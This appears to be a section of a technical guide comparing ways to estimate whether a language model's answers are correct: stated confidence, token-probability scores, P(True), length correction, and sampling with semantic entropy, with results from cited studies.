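P(True) is often divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Using the model's written verdict instead of the probability loses much of the detail. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B to verify its own trivia answers with a yes or no. It approved 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. The same model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74.

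### Why so many answers tie

Stated confidence often ranks answers badly because models give most answers the same few high numbers. When Cacioli asked the seven small models to state their confidence as a percentage for each of 524 trivia answers, an average of 91.7% of the reports were 95% or higher. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

The effect is easiest to see in a signal with only two values. Its AUROC is ½ + ½(a − b), where a is the share of right answers that get the higher value and b is the share of wrong answers that get it. Suppose a model is 60% accurate and gives the higher value to 99% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones. The AUROC is then only 0.53. The lower value would still be a good warning, since 82% of the answers that get it would be wrong, but only 3.4% of all answers would get it.

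In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli looked more closely at Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from the same family. On 1,000 trivia questions, 97.7% of its confidence reports were at the ceiling, and their AUROC was 0.554. If every ceiling report had been the same number, AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.53, so part of the ranking must come from small differences near the top, such as 95 against 100. The entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, had an AUROC of 0.701. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.805, so the activations contained far more information about correctness than the stated confidence.

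The prompt may partly explain the small models' poor results. Cacioli used a one-line request and warns that a fuller prompt might do better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used the more detailed prompt from Tian and colleagues on five models of similar size, three of which Cacioli had also tested. They measured an average AUROC of 0.702 over four datasets. The datasets and the numerical scale also differed from Cacioli's, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the prompt.

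Early results were poor even for the best models. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found an average AUROC of about 0.63 for GPT-4. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six newer models on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions, and found AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88, with GPT-5.2 the highest. The models' answers about their confidence still clustered on a few numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. A model that uses only a few numbers can still rank answers well if it gives the higher numbers more often to right answers than to wrong ones.

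The rise from 0.63 to 0.88 is not a clean measure of progress, because the questions were different. Some of Dai and Wang's figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100% confidence on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, while its overall accuracy was 78%. On a single dataset, those figures would limit AUROC to about 0.57, but the reported value is 0.79. Averaging over three datasets may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.2's figures don't have this conflict, so stated confidence has probably improved in at least some large models.

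Changing the confidence scale has only a modest effect. Dai and Wang found that every model had a higher M-ratio on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. The M-ratio compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model does the task. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Their M-ratio depends on a single cut-off between high and low confidence, so a better value does not guarantee a better AUROC. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the reports stayed bunched near 100. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried a 0–9 scale with Qwen3-32B. The share of reports on the five most common values rose from 92% to 99%, and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve barely changed.

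### Weighting the digits

When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the digits it did not write. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to turn the report into a continuous score. They take the expected value of each digit and add the two together:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The tens contribute 88 and the units 3.5, so the score is 91.5. Another answer that also says "95" but has a probability of 0.99 on the 9 will score higher, and the tie is gone.

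The formula is approximate because its probabilities for the units digit apply only after the tens digit the model actually wrote, and they might be different after another tens digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this because the tens digit contributes most of the total. The formula also cannot produce a score of 100, so a team needs either a separate rule for reports of 100 or a prompt that sets the maximum at 99. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which the model's report starts with "0." and only the next digit counts. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so a 9 means 0.95.

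With Qwen3-32B, digit weighting raised the number of distinct scores per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630. Ranking improved much less. Average AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and the stepwise area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Part of the gain in area probably comes only from how the stepwise method treats ties.

Digit weighting helps mainly by giving a better choice of thresholds. On the movie reviews, it reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the classifications, compared with 39.7% for plain stated confidence. It adds no tokens, and its area was about the same as from averaging four reports, which cost four times as much. However, it requires token probabilities, which Amazon's Bedrock service did not return for Claude.

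### Training a model to report better

Cacioli also tried to train Gemma 3 4B to give more useful confidence reports. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set its target confidence for that question, from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by that percentage.

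The first attempt, which Cacioli registered in advance, used only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had targets close to 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

A second attempt, designed after that failure, used all 2,000 questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages scored 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format alone. But accuracy still fell to 49.7%, or 75 more wrong answers per thousand, possibly because the training set now included 893 questions with a wrong answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test absent from the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. These results come from one model and one training run.

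The trained model nearly always reported a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and it gave each value to about half its answers. Of the answers at 5%, 22% were right, compared with 77% of those at 95%. A team that can review half the answers would catch about three quarters of the errors by checking those at 5%. If the team can review only a tenth, it would have to choose at random among the answers at 5%, but nearly four in five of the answers it checked would be wrong.

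Cacioli compares the trained signal with an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples, and concludes that training recovered about 77.5% of the available discrimination. The comparison is misleading because the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten samples were *correct*, which requires the answer key. If the model repeats a wrong answer ten times, Cacioli's count is zero, but a measure of agreement, which needs no key, would give that answer the highest possible score. The count is a legitimate training target when the answers are known, but it can't be used to find errors in new answers.

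Training also helped in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Its method, CalibSFT, raised the AUROC of the single-digit score from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those in the training data.

### How the protocol changes the result

Published studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. Kim and Kang show that the result can depend on the text that precedes the answer when researchers compute its token probability. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and computed the answer's length-normalized probability after different prompts. The AUROCs are averages over 20 combinations of model and dataset.

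| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.568 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 |
| The full prompt that produced the answer and its stated confidence | 0.757 |

Stated confidence scored 0.702 in all three rows, which is higher than the score it is compared with in the first row and lower than those in the other two. The better signal changed between the first row and the last in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those 13 the confidence intervals supported both results. The change also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

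The request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. When Kim and Kang added parts of the prompt one at a time, the instruction to give only a short guess raised AUROC by 0.109, and the request for a probability lowered it by 0.002. The short-guess instruction probably helped because chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of "Jefferson" on its own depends partly on how unusual such a short reply would be. With multiple-choice questions, where every prompt asked for just a letter, the average shift was only 0.043, and changing the prompt never changed which signal was better.

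Teams comparing the two signals should therefore take the token probabilities from the run that produced the answer. Readers of a published comparison should look for the full prompt, because a statement about whether it asked for confidence is not enough. For example, Kim and Kang note that Tao and colleagues, in their 80-model study, measured token probabilities under a prompt that also asked for confidence.

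Stated confidence also has weaknesses when a model rates an answer from another source. Kim and Kang asked models to rate their confidence in either the reference answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question. Models gave the reference answer higher confidence in 32% of pairs, lower confidence in 22%, and equal confidence in 46%. With ties counted as half, the reference answer scored higher 55% of the time. Wording also affected the ratings. On TriviaQA, models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form.

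Models also rated their own mistakes about 4 points higher than another model's mistakes on the same questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests a related effect by placing the same multiple-choice answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. According to Kim and Kang's summary, models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. A threshold chosen on a model's own answers may therefore not work when the same model checks someone else's.

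*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that methods with good calibration or discrimination often give different scores when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, or give the same score when the meaning of the answer changes. It is safest to fix the exact prompt before measuring AUROC and to measure again after any edit.

A model's confidence can separate correct from incorrect answers much better if the model reasons before stating it. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before giving an answer and a percentage confidence. AUROC was 0.56 with no reasoning, 0.72 with about 200 tokens of reasoning, and 0.88 with much longer reasoning. Accuracy also rose, so some of that gain could reflect better answers. But on the factual questions, 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy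 only rose from 51% to 53%.

Podolak and Verma think the percentage mostly summarizes the alternatives the model considered while reasoning. As evidence, they found that a separate model could recover similar confidence levels from the reasoning alone. On classification, however, reasoning made little difference. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured 0.659 with reasoning and 0.661 without it for Qwen3-32B, and 0.707 with it and 0.691 without it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

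### Whether the report adds to token probability

If a team already has token probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence helps only if the stated number adds information about correctness. Kumaran and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence, from 7,227 trivia questions. Used alone, each signal separated Gemma 3 27B's correct answers from its incorrect ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for the average log-probability of the answer tokens.

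Log-probability and stated confidence differed much more when Kumaran and colleagues used them to predict whether the model would approve its own answer in the later yes-or-no check. Log-probability alone scored 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers, log-probability was no better than chance at 0.481, while stated confidence scored 0.737. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates an answer after writing it, through a process partly independent of the one that generated it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* supports this by showing that interfering with the model's activations at the line break just after the answer disrupted the confidence report.

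This is good evidence that stated confidence is more than a readout of token probability. It is weaker evidence that the extra information helps to find errors, because a model can approve a wrong answer. Adding stated confidence to log-probability and the answer's correctness improved the prediction of the model's verdict from 0.766 to 0.865. The two self-assessments therefore share something besides correctness, which could include the same mistaken belief. If a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer and then approves it in a second check, the reviewer should not treat the approval as independent confirmation.

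## Reading the probability of the generated text

A model computes token probabilities as it generates its answer, but users must decide which ones to include and how to combine them into one score.

### Five scores from one list of probabilities

Suppose an answer has T tokens, and pₜ is the probability the model assigned to the t-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. At that position, the model assigned probability Pₜ(v) to each token v in its vocabulary.

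| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T |
| Length-normalized probability | (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T) |
| Lowest token probability | min(p₁, p₂, …, p_T) |
| Margin at position t | highest Pₜ(v) − second-highest Pₜ(v) |
| Token entropy at position t | −Σ Pₜ(v) log Pₜ(v), summed over all v |

Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order. Perplexity is 1 divided by the length-normalized probability, so low perplexity means high confidence. Low entropy also means high confidence. The margin and the entropy each describe a single position, so a score for the whole answer uses their average or worst value over all positions.

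Suppose someone asks when Thomas Jefferson was born, and the model answers "Jefferson was born in 1743". If we treat each word as one token, the token probabilities might be 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40. The sequence probability is then 0.38, the length-normalized probability is 0.82, and the lowest token probability is 0.40. An answer whose five tokens all had a probability of 0.82 would have almost the same sequence and length-normalized probabilities, 0.37 and 0.82, but its lowest token probability would be 0.82. Of the three scores, only the lowest token probability shows that the doubt in the Jefferson answer is concentrated in the year.

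In longer answers, a single unlikely token lowers the average even less. If the year still has a probability of 0.40 but 49 other tokens have 0.99 each, the length-normalized probability is 0.97, while the lowest token probability is still 0.40.

The margin and the entropy also depend on the probabilities of tokens the model did not write. If the model gave 1743 a probability of 0.40, 1744 a probability of 0.35 and 1745 a probability of 0.25, the margin is 0.05 and the entropy is 1.08 (with natural logarithms). If it gave 1743 the same 0.40 but spread the rest evenly over thirty other years, the margin is 0.38 and the entropy is 2.71. The first case therefore looks more doubtful than the second by margin but less doubtful by entropy. An interface that returns only the 20 most probable tokens is enough to calculate the margin exactly but the entropy only approximately. In the second case,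 those 20 tokens would cover 78% of the probability.

### When a low probability does not mean doubt

A model divides its probability among all the wordings of an answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". This distorts the ranking when some answers can be worded naturally in more ways than others. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of its answers to two questions. If the first answer has one wording and the second has three equally likely ones, their sequence probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and a reviewer would check the second even though the model is equally sure of both.

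One remedy is to draw several samples and group them by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that base models (models without later chat training) are well calibrated on open-ended questions when confidence is measured this way. The probability of a single wording can therefore be a poor guide even when the model's distribution over meanings is informative.

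When the answer must be one of a few labels, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, correct for the probability given to other replies by dividing the chosen label's probability by the total probability of all the allowed labels. For example, a model might give "Yes" 0.50, "No" 0.05 and other ways of starting a reply 0.45. The raw score for "Yes" is 0.50, but the normalized score is 0.50/0.55 ≈ 0.91.

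On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this division raised the AUROC of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 0.457, which is worse than chance, to 0.788. It barely changed GLM-4 9B's average over seven tasks, which went from 0.791 to 0.792. Normalization slightly lowered AUROC in 5 of 35 combinations of model and task, by at most 0.018, although Xie and colleagues write that it consistently helps. The method takes little enough compute to be a sensible default for classification.

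Another problem is that most tokens in a sentence carry its style and not its claim. A model might give one birth year for Jefferson a probability near 1, but give "Jefferson" only 0.3 as the first word because "He" and "Thomas" were also reasonable ways to start. The lowest token probability would then be 0.3, which reflects uncertainty about the wording and not the year. Scoring only the tokens that carry the claim avoids this, and it is easy when the answer is a label or a number in a fixed place. Asking for a short answer also helps because it leaves fewer stylistic tokens.

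Length is another source of error, because the product of the token probabilities shrinks as tokens are added. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, and forty give 0.13.

Even so, *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) found that plain sequence probability separated Llama 3.2 3B's correct answers from its incorrect ones fairly well. AUROC was 0.841 on TriviaQA, 0.838 on GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), 0.836 on SQuAD (reading comprehension) and 0.673 on BoolQ. Confidence stated in a single reply had lower AUROCs on all four, from 0.548 to 0.700. The two methods scored different sets of answers, with accuracies of 61% and 50% on TriviaQA, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

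### Correcting for length

Length normalization removes most of the length effect but can overcorrect. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines relating the length of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs to several uncertainty scores. On German-to-English translation, with both quantities rescaled, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length at a slope of 0.445, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell at slopes of −0.076 and −0.113. Translation quality barely changed with length, so these trends mostly reflect the scores themselves. Perplexity may fall because later tokens are easier to predict once earlier ones have established the subject and phrasing.

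Their correction subtracts the uncertainty that the line predicts for an output of a given length:

corrected uncertainty = u − (α × length + β)

Here u is the original uncertainty, and α and β are the slope and intercept of the line. Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.2. A 20-token output with an uncertainty of 1.5 is 0.3 above its predicted value of 1.2. A 60-token output with an uncertainty of 2.6 is 0.6 below its predicted value of 3.2. The reviewer would see the long output first under the original scores, but the short one first under the corrected scores. Fitting the line requires a set of outputs but no correctness labels.

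In some tasks, longer outputs are worse. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy fell as outputs got longer, probably because harder problems need more steps. Removing the whole effect of length would discard this information about quality, so Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and subtract the predicted quality too. This step requires labelled outputs.

The table shows the average change in PRR. The translation figures use quality scores from an automatic grader called COMET.

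| Score | Translation | Summarization | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

On GSM8K, where long outputs were more often wrong, the correction did not improve sequence probability, perhaps because that measure was already biased against long outputs. Perplexity was biased in favour of them, so it had more room to improve. A team considering this correction should first check whether its own long answers contain more errors than its short ones.

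### Where to read the probability after a chain of reasoning

When a model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, a score can cover the whole trace or just the answer tokens, or it can come from a separate verification pass such as P(True).

The trace has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability of the answer tokens can be a poor measure of confidence in the claim they state. If the last step is "12 × 7 = 84", the model will probably give 84 a probability close to 1 as its final answer, even if it should have added the two numbers.

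*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning, compares single-pass estimators, which reuse the probabilities from the original run, with multi-pass estimators, which run the model again. It concludes that probabilities combined over the full trace are more reliable than those of individual tokens. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) give detailed results, probably from the same study, in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*; the two abstracts are nearly identical. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of math word problems: GSM8K, a harder version called GSMHard, and SVAMP.

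The table gives the calibration error for two of the models. Lower is better.

| Estimator | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace, plain average | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.006 | 0.144 |
| Whole trace, length-normalized | 0.117 | 0.320 | 0.018 | 0.128 |
| Answer tokens, plain average | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.042 | 0.190 |
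| P(True) | 0.097 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| *Model accuracy* | *82.4%* | *35.0%* | *95.8%* | *81.0%* |

The plain average over the whole trace was better calibrated than that over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the calibration error of the answer-token average equals the model's error rate (4.2% on GSM8K and 19.0% on GSMHard), as we'd expect if nearly every final answer had a probability close to 1.

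None of these figures measures ranking, and Ma and colleagues report no AUROC. An overconfident estimator can improve its calibration just by lowering its scores for right and wrong answers alike. On GSMHard, length normalization had lower calibration error than the plain average for all five models, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that occasional low-probability steps reveal mistakes. That may be right, but a length-normalized probability can never be higher than the plain average of the same tokens, so it would tend to have the lower error on a hard dataset anyway.

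The study's best evidence that the whole trace helps with ranking is a plot of average token probability for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The averages for correct and incorrect responses start out together and move apart as the trace goes on. But without an AUROC, we can't tell how much individual responses in the two groups overlap.

To reduce the computation needed for verification, Ma and colleagues added the verification question to the end of the original run, which cut the number of tokens processed by an average of 88%. Calibration was at least as good as with standard P(True) in 10 of the 15 combinations. In some of the others it was much worse. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSMHard, for example, the error rose from 0.251 to 0.481.

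Monte Carlo dropout keeps the trace fixed and reruns the model with random parts of the network switched off. If the probabilities of the answer tokens vary a lot between runs, confidence is low. The method was better calibrated than P(True) on GSMHard for all five models, but it needs about five extra passes and access to the model's weights. Ma and colleagues also chose the dropout rate using 100 labelled problems from each dataset, an advantage the other estimators in the table did not have.

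Xie and colleagues tested how well a verification pass ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They asked five models whether their own GSM8K answers were correct and used the normalized probability of "Yes" as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.686 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.801 for Gemma 3 12B. Hobelsberger's AUROC of 0.838 for sequence probability comes from a different model, so it does not show that the verification pass is worse. Anyone with labelled problems can compute all three scores and compare them. They should also check that high scores go with correct answers, because the relationship can reverse in reasoning mode.

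### How training changes the scores

In the same study, Xie and colleagues tested how further training affects these probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, so the model should learn to give a token a probability of 70% where that token comes next 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning instead raises the probability of whatever earns more reward. Even a small advantage in reward, repeated over many updates, can push a probability close to 100%.

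Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B three kinds of further training on the same data: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and DPO (which trains a model to prefer one answer over another). The figures are averages over seven tasks, of which three use the yes-or-no self-check and four use the normalized probability of a label.

| Training | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
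| None (the released model) | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The table supports this only for DPO's effect on how well confidence ranks answers. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, and both methods reduced calibration error, which the paper attributes to higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning before its release, so the experiment can't show how much damage that earlier training did.

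The gain from supervised fine-tuning is large, but the training data covered the same seven tasks and included examples of the self-check. The gain may shrink on unfamiliar questions, as it did when Cacioli tested a fine-tuned Gemma on MMLU.

Fine-tuning also spread the scores out, which makes thresholds more useful. In one test, the system searched for documents whenever confidence in a TriviaQA answer fell below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because very few scores lay between those values. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. A review team using the released model would have trouble setting a threshold that flags only as many answers as it can check. It could instead select answers by rank, if its software kept enough decimal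 places to separate the scores.

### Which commercial interfaces return token probabilities

Commercial access to these probabilities varies by model and setting, and it has sometimes changed suddenly. Most of the evidence for this comes from users' own tests, posted on the providers' forums.

At OpenAI, access seems to depend on turning reasoning off. In a January 2026 post titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got token probabilities from both models with the reasoning effort set to "none". The list of probabilities was empty when the user also turned on structured outputs, which force a reply into a fixed format. This is inconvenient for classification, which often uses fixed formats. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread last active in March 2026, GPT-5.4 returned token probabilities at the same setting but GPT-5.4 mini did not. According to an OpenAI error message quoted in the thread,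 reasoning models do not support token probabilities. The older GPT-4.1 nano returned them in a test posted in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, last active in January 2026.

Newer OpenAI models may not offer this option. As of October 2026, OpenAI lists "none" as a reasoning setting for GPT-5.6 but says that GPT-6.1 Sol does not support it. If token probabilities still require that setting, GPT-6.1 Sol cannot return them.

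Google has withdrawn access to token probabilities for some Gemini models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that Google's Vertex AI service began rejecting requests for them from the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, although the same requests had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt had found by late August 2026 that neither model returned them through Vertex AI or Google's AI Studio, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Access for 2.5 Flash may not last either, since a user had earlier reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that it had stopped overnight.

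Scoring a whole reasoning trace is therefore mainly an option for teams that run open-weight models themselves. Xie and colleagues, for example, used vLLM, a popular program for running such models, to read the 20 most probable tokens at a position. A team that depends on a commercial interface should test the exact model, settings and output format it plans to use, and test again before every model upgrade.

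## Sampling several answers and measuring agreement

A team without access to a model's token probabilities can still ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the number of samples and the temperature. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten samples at temperature 1 and found that the details of the sampling made little difference.
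2. Send the prompt as a separate request for each sample. If the model writes ten answers in one reply, each answer depends on the ones before it. A cache that returns stored replies would also create false agreement.
3. Extract the answer from each reply. If the reply includes reasoning, only the conclusion should count, because two explanations rarely match. Refusals need a rule of their own. In an experiment with GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues assigned maximum uncertainty when more than half the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".
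4. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Software can compare final numbers directly and can group programs by what they output.
5. Compute a score from the sizes of the groups.

The majority share is the fraction of samples in the largest group. The number of groups is simply how many different answers the model gave. Semantic entropy rises as the samples spread over more groups, or more evenly over the same ones:

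semantic entropy = −Σ p_g ln p_g

Here p_g is the share of samples in group g. The entropy is 0 when all the samples agree. With ten samples, it reaches its maximum of ln 10 = 2.30 when all ten differ.

Suppose a model names Australia's capital ten times, with four replies of "Canberra", three of "It is Canberra" and three of "Sydney".

| | Grouped by wording | Grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | 4, 3, 3 | 7, 3 |
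| Majority share | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Number of groups | 3 | 2 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.09 | 0.61 |

Grouping the answers by meaning gives an entropy of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. Grouping them by wording makes the model look much less certain, although seven of its ten answers name the same city.

The three scores can also conflict. If the three wrong answers were Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, the majority share would still be 0.7, but there would be four groups and the entropy would rise to 0.94.

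Entropy and the number of groups are the same whichever answer is submitted, so a system that does not always submit the majority answer should instead use the share of samples that match its submitted answer.

The formula above gives the discrete version of semantic entropy, which counts every sample equally. The standard version weights each sample by its length-normalized probability and rescales the group totals to add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly, so a team without token probabilities can use the discrete version with little loss in performance.

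### Deciding which answers mean the same

One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The entailment judge needs the question as well as the two answers, because an answer like "Canberra" is not a claim on its own.

The grouping algorithm compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if the two entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. When all ten answers differ, the algorithm compares 45 pairs and makes up to two entailment judgments for each.

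The judge can be a general chat model or a smaller model trained to recognize entailment. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for one-sentence answers because its judgments agreed well with people's. DeBERTa, a much smaller model, is a common alternative. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, found that DeBERTa's mistakes occasionally put two identical strings in different groups. Matching identical strings before calling the judge prevents this.

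Mutual entailment can also be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put the answers in two groups and the model looked uncertain. For many purposes the difference would not matter. Asking for a fixed level of detail, such as the year only, can reduce this problem.

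Lin, Trivedi and Sun avoid all-or-nothing grouping by giving each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. They use DeBERTa to estimate the probability that each answer entails the other, and average the two probabilities. The confidence in an answer is its average similarity to all the samples, including itself.

For example, three samples might name the city of the god Zeus as "Olympia", "Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". Suppose the first two have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to "Corinth". The first two then score (1 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 0.63 each, and "Corinth" scores (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.40. If every similarity were 0 or 1 and the judgments were consistent, this score would equal the share of samples in the answer's group.

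Another of their scores estimates the number of meanings among the samples and can be fractional. It treats the samples as a network linked by their similarities, and computes the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the network divides into clusters. The score is Σ max(0, 1 − λ), which equals the number of clusters when they are completely separate. Ten answers to a question about which band Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters belonged to scored slightly above 2. Answers to a question about how the singer Kathleen Ferrier died varied more and scored almost 6.

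With LLaMA on TriviaQA, the eigenvalue score had an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 85.0, compared with 79.2 for semantic entropy and 78.8 for the number of groups. With LLaMA 2, semantic entropy did slightly better than the eigenvalue score, at 94.0 compared with 93.1. The choice among Lin, Trivedi and Sun's own formulas mattered less than how similarity was measured. Measuring it by the absence of contradiction, for instance, failed on a question about why the plague of Athens was so devastating. The sampled answers were unrelated and mostly poor, such as "a large flock of birds", but few contradicted each other, so the uncertainty score was low.

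### The evidence for semantic entropy

A study by Farquhar and colleagues made semantic entropy a standard method. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five datasets. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics. The models answered in one sentence, and GPT-4 compared a separate low-temperature answer with the reference. The AUROCs are averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

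| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with samples and worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Grouping sentence-length answers by meaning before computing entropy raised the score by about 0.10. Semantic entropy was also consistent across model families and sizes, averaging between 0.78 and 0.81. The trained classifier, however, did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

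Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers. Farquhar and colleagues withheld these to make the models guess more often, because the models made too few errors to study when they had the passages. This choice favoured semantic entropy. A system that supplies documents to the model may produce fewer wild guesses and more misreadings, which might be harder to detect with semantic entropy.

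P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in more capable models. Ciosek and colleagues later tested a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model released in 2025. On four datasets, discrete semantic entropy from five samples scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than P(True).

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and mistakes the model learned from false training data. The AUROC of 0.790 covers all wrong answers, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations.

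They also argue that confabulations must be a main category of error, since semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that could have learned to detect other kinds. This is weak evidence, because the classifier was simple and had at most 400 training questions per dataset, so it may have done worse for other reasons.

### Estimating entropy from fewer samples

Ten samples may miss some of the answers a model could give, in which case the discrete formula underestimates the entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The method estimates coverage as 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of groups with only one member and n is the number of samples.

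In the example with seven answers of Canberra and one each of Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, f₁ is 3 and the coverage is 0.7. The method assumes that the other 30% of the probability belongs to answers that have not appeared yet. Dividing the four observed groups by 0.7 gives an estimate of 5.7 possible meanings. With seven answers of Canberra and three of Sydney, f₁ is 0 and the estimate stays at two.

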